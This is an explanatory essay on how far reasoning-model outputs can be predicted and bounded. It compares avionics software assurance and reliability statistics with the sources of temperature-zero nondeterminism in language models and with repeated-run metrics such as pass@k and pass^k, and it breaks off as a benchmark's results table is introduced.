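# How far the outputs of reasoning models can be predicted and bounded

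## How conventional software is bounded, and how a reasoning model differs

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. It writes down an approach, checks it, and often switches to another. Many reasoning models also work as agents, which means they act through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and read the result of each action before choosing the next. Nobody lists the possible behaviour of such a system in advance, so it is hard to predict what it will do with a new task, how often it will go wrong, and how bad the worst outcome could be.

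Engineers have asked for decades how far the outputs of ordinary software can be predicted and bounded, most insistently where a fault could kill people. The natural standard of comparison for a reasoning model is what engineers can and cannot guarantee about such safety-critical software.

### Flight software: requirements, tests and coverage

Developers of airliner software mostly follow DO-178C, a document that the American standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). Software falls into one of five levels according to the worst effect its malfunction could have on the aircraft (Holloway and Graydon, *Explicate ’78*, 2018). Level A is the most critical, and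 Level E has no objectives to meet.

Testing conventional software starts with a finite list of written requirements, each specific enough to check. Testers derive their tests from that list and record which requirement each test covers, so that an auditor can confirm every requirement was tested. For example, an output might be required to switch on when altitude exceeds 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 would pass even if the programmer had typed a quite different threshold between them. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) recommends testing just below the threshold, exactly on it and just above it, at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501.

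Tests of this kind show that the software does what the list requires, but not that it does nothing else, because code that corresponds to no requirement may never run during the tests. So a second check, structural coverage analysis, measures how much of the program the requirements-based tests exercised. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* sets out how much they must exercise at each level. Level D needs no structural coverage. At level C the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B every decision in the program must also come out both true and false. Level A adds "modified condition/decision coverage", which requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

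As an example of the level A criterion, suppose that an engine's thrust reverser may open only if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels (condition A) and the pilot has pulled the lever (condition B). The table shows the correct result for each combination, followed by the results of three programs that each contain a mistake.

| A | B | Correct: A and B | Mistake: A or B | Mistake: A alone | Mistake: A equals B |
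|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | true | true | false |
| false | false | false | false | false | true |

The top and bottom rows would satisfy level B, since the decision comes out once true and once false. But a program that used "A or B" by mistake, or one that ignored the lever, would also pass those two tests. Level A requires the top three rows. Only A changes between rows one and two, and the outcome changes with it, which shows that A affects the outcome independently. Rows one and three show the same for B. A program with either mistake would fail at least one of these three tests.

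This takes at least about n + 1 tests for n conditions, while trying every combination takes 2^n. With two conditions, the saving is one test. With 36, the minimum is 37 tests instead of nearly 69 billion, which would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of some 20,000 logical expressions from five airborne units, in which two expressions had 36 conditions or more.

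Running fewer tests can leave errors undetected, as the last column shows. If a programmer mistakenly wrote "A equals B", the code would pass all three tests, but the reverser would open in mid-air with nobody touching the lever. Coverage measures how thorough the testing was, but it doesn't prove that the software handles the untested cases correctly.

DO-178C is also limited because, as Holloway points out, it concerns correctness and not safety as such. Software that meets its requirements is safe if those requirements include everything that safety demands, and other people have to ensure that they do in a separate safety analysis. Holloway wrote in 2012 that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the fault lay in what the designers had asked the flight-control software to do. It behaved as designed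 when it pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor.

### Code written so that it can be analysed

Engineers trust flight code partly because they test it, and partly because they write it in a plain style so that a tool or a reader can work out its limits without running it. *The Power of 10*, Holzmann's set of rules from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, bans recursion, in which a function calls itself, and requires a fixed upper limit on every loop. Without recursion, an analyst can calculate in advance the most stack memory the program will use. Loop limits make it possible to calculate the maximum running time too. If a loop runs at most 100 times and each pass takes at most 20 microseconds, the loop takes at most 2 milliseconds.

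Calculations of this sort lead to a "worst-case execution time", an upper bound on how long a task can run. In *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues call finding this bound a necessary step for any system with hard deadlines. Even this calculation is difficult on a modern processor, because the time an instruction takes depends on what ran before it.

Such restrictions are necessary because no general method can determine what an arbitrary program does. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has such a property.

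The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints the word "fire". For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then, if P stops, prints "fire". The new program prints "fire" only if P stops, so the checker could be used to decide whether P stops. Since no procedure can do that for every P, the checker cannot exist.

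The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it allows a proof about a particular program, or a method that works for a restricted class of programs. Limiting loops and banning recursion creates such a class.

### Deterministic and predictable are different properties

Determinism and predictability are different properties, so chance alone does not explain how a reasoning model differs from flight software. A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the input and the starting state are the same. It is predictable if someone can say in advance, with stated accuracy, what it will do or how often. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, argue that software is often deterministic without being predictable, and that statistics is then the right tool for describing it.

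One example is the pseudo-random number generator, a program that always returns the same number for the same starting value but is designed so that nobody can guess that number faster than by running it. Another comes from chaos theory, where a program starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Each step is exact, simple arithmetic, but a small difference between two starting values roughly doubles at each step on average. A difference in the sixteenth decimal place, about where a computer rounds, therefore becomes large enough to dominate the result after about fifty steps. If a program runs this loop a million times and then branches on whether x is below 0.5, it is deterministic, but nobody can say beforehand which branch it will take.

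A deterministic program can be described statistically even though nothing inside it is random. It always succeeds or always fails on a given input, but inputs arrive from the world with certain frequencies, so its probability of failure is the share of arriving inputs on which it fails. Similarly, physics fixes how a thrown die lands, and the odds come from not knowing the details of the throw.

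Not everyone in the field has accepted this. Hayhurst and colleagues write that the statistical methods of quality assurance used for physical devices do not apply to software, and they give this as a reason for relying on coverage. They have a point, because software does not wear out and its faults are present from the start. But this supports only the narrower conclusion that a program's failure rate depends on its inputs, so a rate measured on one stream of inputs may not hold on another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), who approach the question statistically, note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that there was no known way to convert one figure into the other. This matters for language models, because their makers measure them on benchmark questions and then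 release them to people who ask other things.

Strict determinism is hard to maintain outside the laboratory. According to Ladkin and colleagues, it requires hardware without intermittent faults, no stored data carried over between sessions, no races between processes, and no connection to anything that changes, even a clock. An agent that reads web pages and edits files breaks most of these conditions, regardless of any randomness in how its model generates tokens.

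### How much a clean test record is worth

If failure is a matter of probability, testers can estimate it, and the simplest case is a test campaign in which nothing goes wrong. Let each trial fail with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, so clean a record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to reject any value of p under which the record would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives solves the equation

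(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. The bound is 3% after 100 such trials (2.95% without the approximation) and 0.1% after 3,000. The 95% means that if the true failure probability were higher than the bound, that many trials would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

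The bound depends on independent trials, a constant failure probability, test inputs that resemble those of real use, and someone noticing each failure when it happens.

For software that runs continuously, the rule of three counts hours instead of trials. Littlewood and Strigini cite the best-known requirement in civil aviation, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They estimate that a system failing at that rate would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, supporting the figure by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system or 342 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

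Butler and Finelli also made this case in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They started from the same expression, 1 − (1 − p)^n, for the chance of at least one failure in n inputs, but took a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

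They also examined the obvious ways around the problem. One is to chart how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. On data from one experimental program, the fitted curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 more bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write three versions and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion, which would be rare enough. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, coinciding failures were far more common than they would be if the failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give a plausible reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate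 teams tend to fail on the same ones. The finding should worry anyone who plans to run a reasoning model several times and take the majority answer, because those runs share the same model as well as the same hard inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result using Bayesian reasoning, which means working out what an observer should believe after seeing the tests. An observer who starts out knowing almost nothing about a system and watches it run for T hours without failure should give even odds that it will last another T hours. Earlier knowledge could in principle justify more confidence, but it would have to be almost as strong as the conclusion it supports. To conclude after a thousand hours of testing that the system's median life is a million hours, the observer must essentially have believed it beforehand.

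Testing alone therefore cannot establish such rates for conventional software either, and aviation does not require them for software. The billion-hour requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, excludes software faults. DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development process, because its drafters had no confidence in the available methods; *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the passage. Confidence in flight software comes from simple code, traceable requirements, analysis, small changes to proven designs and, eventually, millions of hours in service. This basis is weaker than the record of air travel might suggest. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) finds that expensive analyses in support of such claims turn out wrong very often. It is still more than anyone has for a reasoning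 model, because of the way such a model works.

### How a reasoning model and an agent produce their output

The core of a reasoning model is a neural network, a long calculation with billions of numbers, called weights, that are fixed during training. The network takes all the text so far as input and outputs a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 tokens or more. The software then turns the scores into probabilities. Each token's probability is proportional to e^(s/T), where s is its score and T is a setting called the temperature. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1, and about 87%, 12% and 2% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%. Always choosing the most probable token is called greedy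 decoding.

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text. Each draw therefore depends on all the earlier ones. Even if the most probable token has a probability of 99.9% at every step, the chance of drawing it every time is only 37% over 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 over 10,000 tokens. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, though rounding differences in the hardware can still change which token ranks as most probable.

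A reasoning model's distinguishing feature is its reasoning trace, the text it writes before the answer. Asked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21, a model might try 4 and 6, calculate that their product is 24, note that this is too large, and go on to 3 and 7. Nobody programmed that order of attempts. Training rewarded traces that ended in correct answers, so habits that helped produce them, such as checking a result and starting again, became more common. A second run on the same question may start with 5 and 5, or set up a quadratic equation, and reach the same answer. When the model abandons a line of thought, the false start stays in the text, and every later token depends on it.

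An agent adds a loop around the model. An ordinary program gives the model a task and a list of tools. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out, appends the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model indicates that the task is finished or the program stops it. An agent repairing a piece of software may open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message, undo the change and try something else, perhaps dozens of times. Unlike a model working alone, an agent depends on results from an outside world that differs from one run to the next, so a slow web page can send two otherwise identical runs in different directions. Its actions can also have lasting effects. A model can drop an idea without consequence, but trying again does not undo an email it has sent or restore a database it has deleted.

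Almost nothing in DO-178C carries over to reasoning models. No finite list of requirements describes how to answer every question a person might type. Structural coverage is easy to achieve but useless, because a single short prompt runs nearly every statement of the program that drives the network, while what the model has learned is in its weights rather than in branches of the code. A cap on the number of tokens does limit the loop, but it doesn't make the content of those tokens easier to predict.

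A model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit is finite, so Rice's theorem does not rule out settling any question about it, in principle, by trying every case. The obstacle is the number of cases. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, far more than the 2^36 combinations that made exhaustive testing impractical in avionics.

### Four things one may want to bound

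"Can its behaviour be bounded?" is really several questions, and a good answer to one may be no help with another.

Someone may want a model to be consistent, meaning that it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. This requirement can cover the final answer alone or also the reasoning trace. Two runs that try different pairs of numbers and both end at 3 and 7 give the same answer through different traces. For an agent, the actions matter too, since one run may reach a correct result after deleting something that another run left alone. A consistent model is not necessarily correct, because it can give the same wrong answer every time.

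The error rate is the share of runs that end in a wrong result, over a stated range of tasks. Because it is an average, it doesn't show what the errors are. An accounting agent that fails on one invoice in a hundred could be leaving that invoice unpaid or paying it a thousand times.

Conventional software and reasoning models differ in how engineers can limit the worst case, the most harmful thing that any run can do. For flight software, the safety analysis addresses the worst case before anyone writes code. For an agent built on a reasoning model, the most dependable limits lie outside the model, in what its tools permit. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete the records, whatever its reasoning trace contains, as long as the access control has no vulnerability.

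The last of the four is the length or cost of a run, measured in tokens, tool calls, hours or money. It is the counterpart of worst-case execution time and the easiest to limit, because the surrounding program can stop the model at a fixed number of tokens. The model may not have produced an answer by then.

Limits can be hard or statistical. A hard bound is one that no run can exceed, because something enforces it or someone has proved it, such as a token cap, a loop limit or a missing network connection. A statistical bound, such as the one given by the rule of three, limits how often something happens. It is inferred from samples and valid only under stated assumptions. Hard bounds also rest on assumptions, but fewer. Ladkin and colleagues note that a program with a complete proof of correctness can still fail on a faulty processor. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a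 formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. In 1993 they knew of no application simple enough for proof to give practically complete assurance, but that was before the operating-system kernel seL4 was verified.

A statistical bound on a reasoning model's failure rate depends on what counts as a trial. Testers of deterministic software vary the inputs, because running the same input twice adds no information. A reasoning model's output varies with both the prompt and the random draws, and a test can sample either. If one prompt runs 3,000 times without a failure, the failure rate on that prompt is bounded at 0.1%, but the test gives no bound for other prompts. Running 3,000 different prompts once each without a failure bounds the average failure rate across prompts of that sort at 0.1%, though a kind of request that makes up one in 2,000 of them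 could still fail every time.

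## Different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, even though it makes no random draws. This happens both on commercial services and when researchers run open models on their own machines. The cause is rounding in the arithmetic, which affects reasoning models far more than models that answer directly.

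### From a rounding difference to a different answer

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Because of this rounding, the sum of several numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is just over half the distance from 1 to the next available number, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again. FP32, a 32-bit format with far more digits, gives the same total in both orders. FP16, another 16-bit format, is eight times finer than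 BF16 but still much coarser than FP32.

A model computes each token's score from sums with thousands of terms. The order of addition in those sums depends on how the software divides the work among the cores of a graphics processor (GPU). A server handles several users' requests together, in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. The type and number of GPUs also affect how the work is divided.

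*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, attributes the different answers mainly to changes in batch size. A busy server groups more requests together than a quiet one. The server is deterministic if its input includes everybody's requests, but each user sees only their own. Yuan and colleagues repeat a common explanation, that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. The Thinking Machines paper shows that this is not the main cause, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives identical results every time.

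Most rounding differences have no effect because the most probable token is usually well ahead of the next, but sometimes two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two runs on one question that produced the same text until the most probable next tokens were "know" and "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding selected "know". In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it selected "have".

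Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batch size changes a model's choice of token. They ran a small model in FP16 on the same text, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared 32,640 token choices. Of these, 62 (0.19%) changed. In all 62, the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which makes the leading token at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. About one in 23 of all the choices was that close.

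Even a flip rate of 0.19% can change much of an answer, because every later token depends on the one that changed. If flips were independent and happened at that rate, a 1,000-token answer would have a 15% chance of containing none, and a 10,000-token reasoning trace would have about one chance in 180 million. The true rate varies with the model, the number format and the batch, but a long trace has many places where rounding can change a token. After the first change, the model may set up the problem differently or miss a mistake that it caught in the other run.

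### Twelve hardware and batch settings

To measure the effect on whole answers, Yuan and colleagues ran four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, at temperature zero on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Two were reasoning models from DeepSeek and two were ordinary models. Each model ran under 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated the runs in BF16, FP16 and FP32. With exact arithmetic, the 12 settings would have produced identical text.

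The table gives their results on AIME'24, a set of 30 questions from a school mathematics competition. The accuracy columns show the standard deviation across the 12 settings, in percentage points. The length columns show the standard deviation of the number of tokens per answer, averaged over the questions.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
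|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

Each question is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is nearly three questions out of 30. A researcher who changed a training method and the GPU at the same time could easily credit the method with a gain that came from the GPU.

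The models' different token limits explain part of the contrast in length, but not all of it. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the two ordinary models only 2,048, which by itself would have kept the ordinary models' standard deviation below about 1,100. Their actual standard deviations were much lower, at 119 and 211.

FP32 did not eliminate variation on every benchmark. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the first model in the table had standard deviations of 0.12 points in accuracy and 139 tokens in length. About 2% of its answers differed between settings, compared with more than 90% in BF16. Finer rounding makes flips rarer, but they can still happen because the total depends on the order of addition.

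Researchers who only need an average can get a stable one by sampling each question many times at a higher temperature. With 64 runs per AIME question, the mean accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across six settings of 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. FP32 is more precise than BF16, so its larger standard deviation suggests that rounding was no longer the main source of variation. Random sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.8 points if, for example, the model had either a 15% or an 85% chance of answering each question correctly. Yuan and colleagues recommend repeated sampling when enough compute is available, and FP32 for anyone who relies on a single greedy run.

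### Fixing the order of addition

Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before each multiplication. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of the MATH500 answers differed between settings.

LayerCast shrinks the rounding differences, while Thinking Machines Lab eliminated those caused by batch size. The lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, to add up each sum in the same order regardless of batch size. The hardest case was attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens. Standard software would split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 to spread them over four groups of cores, and would use a different number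 of pieces when the load changed. The rewritten kernel uses a fixed piece size of 256, with the remaining 232 tokens in the last piece, so the grouping no longer depends on the load.

The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than those in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. With standard kernels it got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The model answered without a reasoning trace and stopped at 1,000 tokens, so a reasoning model's answers on standard kernels would have had more opportunities to diverge.

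The new kernels were slower. A batch of 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. Thinking Machines Lab had put little work into optimising them, so the gap could narrow further. The kernels guarantee that identical requests produce identical text however busy the server is, but only for one type of hardware and one version of the software. A different GPU may still give a different answer.

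### Cheaper fixes and where they fail

Several groups have since looked for ways to reduce the extra computation. One approach is to do it only when the top token scores are nearly tied, since the chosen token flips only then. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* on a related problem, where two servers run the same model, one in BF16 and the other in FP16. Repeated runs in either format were identical, but between formats 49% to 100% of prompts gave different text, depending on the model and benchmark. Their method recalculates the network's last step, which produces the token scores, in FP32 whenever the top two scores are within 0.001 of each other. The recalculation occurred at about 1% of tokens and slowed the model by less than 4%.

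On one type of GPU, the share of prompts with identical output rose by 22 to 36 percentage points in some models and did not rise in others. The gain disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, which are common on a busy server, and nearly disappeared when the whole model ran in FP8, a coarser 8-bit format. In both cases, too much of the error arose earlier in the network for a correction at the last step to remove. Also using FP32 for some of the earlier layers reduced agreement from 63% to 44%.

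Another method, MarginGate, recalculates a token in a fixed way when the top two candidates have close scores. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, it made whole answers repeatable on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, but it had to check 18.6% of the tokens.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to train near-ties out of the model. They fine-tuned a model of half a billion weights with a penalty that applied whenever its top two scores were too close, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on the same arithmetic problems without the penalty. With the penalty, the share of answers that changed between a batch of one and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The benefit did not carry over to programming problems. The remaining flips happened at score gaps as wide as before, because training had not changed the size of the rounding errors, so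 a developer who wanted a guarantee would still need to check tokens at the same threshold.

The same researchers found that rounding differences can appear or disappear depending on the length of the text and the batch size. With text exactly 512 tokens long, one model showed none at any batch size they tried. At 384 tokens there were none in a batch of 32, but in batches of 8 and 16 about 54% of the gaps between the top two scores changed. A developer who tested only at 512 tokens could wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic or that a fix had worked.

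Settings other than batch size and number format also affect the output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) switched between two widely used software libraries for attention and changed nothing else. The text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts in three families of models. Repeated runs of one of those models with the same library differed on fewer than 1% of prompts.

### What repeatability is good for

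The text of an answer can change without changing the result. Verma tested prefix caching, a shortcut that stores the calculations for an opening shared by many prompts. Turning it on changed the text of 34% to 47% of answers to school arithmetic problems, but average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point in each of three models. Between 1% and 2% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar number went from wrong to right. Du and colleagues found a larger effect in one 3-billion-weight model. Switching between the number formats BF16 and FP16 changed whether its final answer was correct on 19% of arithmetic prompts. When the same model wrote programs, only 26% were identical in the two formats, but 98% had the same test outcome.

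Verma distinguishes three requirements. Someone comparing models needs average scores to stay within a stated range. A company changing its server software needs the results of its own tasks to stay within a tolerance. Only some users need every token to be the same, and only they must accept the overhead of deterministic kernels.

If a model's output is repeatable, an engineer looking for a bug can change one component, run the same prompts and attribute any new output to the change. An auditor investigating a harmful answer can also reproduce it. Exact replay requires a detailed record. Verma's list includes the exact model version and prompt bytes, the software and driver versions, the type and number of GPUs, the state of the cache and the other requests in the batch. For an agent, the record would also need the result of every tool call.

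Repeatability also helps in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. The program that generates the attempts and the one that trains the model on them normally calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, performance collapsed partway through training when this mismatch was left uncorrected. Training went smoothly when the two programs agreed exactly, although a standard statistical correction also worked.

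If a model is deterministic, testers need only one run to learn what it does with a given prompt. On a standard server, one run may not be enough. A single test of the Feynman prompt would have had a 99.2% chance of missing the less common birthplace. But determinism doesn't let testers predict what the model will do with a reworded prompt. Rewording changes the numbers inside the network far more than rounding does, so testers have to try reworded prompts separately, as in the Princeton reliability study described later. Determinism also makes an arbitrary choice look firm. A model that gives "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64% has almost no preference between them, but a deterministic system will write "have" every time.

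### Whether determinism hides what a model can do

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make the strongest form of this objection in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that a language model is a probability distribution over possible answers, and that enforcing one answer per prompt hides what the model can do and how it can fail. They accept that debugging, regression tests and forensic audits need exact repetition, but oppose making it the normal way to run or evaluate a model. They want to keep the distribution of answers and their meaning stable instead.

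A test at temperature zero can miss harmful outputs. Suppose that a model's most probable answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, but 1% of sampled answers are harmful. The test finds no failure, yet a user who samples 16 answers has about a 15% chance (1 − 0.99^16) of getting at least one harmful one. Such a test can also understate ability. If 60% of sampled answers to a question are correct but the temperature-zero answer is wrong, the model scores zero on that question, while a majority vote over nine independent samples is right about 73% of the time.

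The arithmetic is correct, and it is a good reason not to judge a model by its greedy answers if it will run at a higher temperature. It is a weak argument against deterministic kernels, because they do not require a temperature of zero. The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which repeats them if it is given the same starting value, called a seed. With kernels that always add in the same order, a tester can sample 1,000 answers from 1,000 seeds, see how they vary, and reproduce any one of them. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from rounding effects at the start of their paper, but their experiments compare one greedy answer with many sampled ones, which tests only the effect of sampling.

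Rounding differences also add variation without sampling a model's alternatives in proportion to their probability. The 992 to 8 split over Feynman's birthplace depended on how requests were batched, and it need not match the probabilities the model gave the two phrases. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the software switches between a few fixed orders of addition.

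The paper's numerical results add little support. The caption to its main table on reasoning calls the contents "simulated values", the caption to the table on harmful requests refers to "our simulations", and a figure showing accuracy against the number of samples is labeled "Placeholder". The comparison on reasoning also favors sampling, because a question counts as solved if any of 16 sampled attempts is correct, while greedy decoding gets only one attempt. A user who cannot tell which of the 16 answers is right would not get that advantage.

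## Easy questions asked again and again: Humanity's First Exam

An ordinary software test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. If part of the program varies from run to run, such as a database that other people update, developers usually replace it during the test with a fake that always returns the same value. The AI Alliance points out in *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism* that using a fake doesn't work for a program built around a generative model, because the model is both the part that varies and the part that most needs testing. Two correct answers can also differ in wording, and an exact comparison would reject one of them. Testers therefore use a looser check than an exact match, or run the same test several times and count the successes.

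### Checking properties and relations

A property test checks a statement that should hold for every input. Hughes's *Specification Based Testing with QuickCheck* gives the example that reversing a list twice must return the original list. QuickCheck, which Hughes co-wrote, generates random lists and checks each one. When a list fails, it looks for the smallest similar list that also fails, to make the bug easier to find. A tester could similarly check that a language model's summary has fewer than 100 words, however the model phrases it. Passing a property test is usually necessary for correctness but not sufficient, since a function that returned every list unchanged would pass the reversal test.

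A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks how the two outputs relate. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives the example of squaring. Negating a number should leave its square unchanged, and a tester can check this without knowing what the square is. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) applied the idea to language in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They asked GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another, then paraphrased the input and asked again. The model first answered that it could not tell, then that the sentence did follow. At least one answer had to be wrong, and a program could detect this without anyone labelling the correct one.

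Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 such tests on three older models, and on average 18% of the tests failed. When they examined 937 failures by hand, only about 62% were real errors. The rest included cases where the paraphrase had changed the meaning or both answers were acceptable. Property and metamorphic tests are a starting point for agents, whose tools and memory add more sources of variation, but according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) there is still no comprehensive framework.

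Neither kind of test measures how often a model gets a particular question right. Testers measure that by running the same prompt repeatedly. For example, they might get five correct answers in six runs.

### At least one success, or all of them

Testers summarise repeated runs with two scores. The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k, which Mark Chen and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It suits programming, where someone can try several candidate programs and keep one that works. The probability that all k runs succeed is pass^k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents, which need to get it right for every customer. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

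pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.9 and k = 4, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%.

Testers don't know p, so they estimate both scores from n runs with c successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. If five of six runs succeed, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of these leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every choice includes at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Putting 5/6 into the formula p^k would give 48% for pass^4. The counting formulas are correct on average, whereas this shortcut is too high on average and the matching shortcut for pass@k is too low.

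According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), estimating pass@k requires independent runs, and the number of runs must be reasonably large relative to k. Six runs are few for k = 4. The estimate of pass^4 for a single prompt can only be 0%, 7%, 33% or 100%, so it is very rough. An average over hundreds of prompts is much more precise.

### 544 prompts, six runs each

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) used these scores in *Humanity's First Exam* to measure how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. They wrote 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question, called the seed, and three variants that need the same skill. In one family, each prompt comes with a picture of words in coloured letters. The seed asks for the colour of the second letter in each word, and the variants ask about the third letters, the vowels and the second consonants.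 Other families involve counting objects, following arrows, sorting lists or obeying formatting instructions.

Humanity's First Exam ran each prompt six times on 18 models without tools, for a total of 58,752 runs. A grading model compared each final answer with a reference answer and ignored the reasoning trace.

The main score, family pass^4, is the product of the pass^4 scores of the four prompts in a family. It estimates the chance that 16 runs, four on each prompt, are all correct. The table gives results for nine of the models at the highest reasoning effort tested. The last column shows how often all 16 runs would succeed if each run independently had a chance of success equal to the single-run score.

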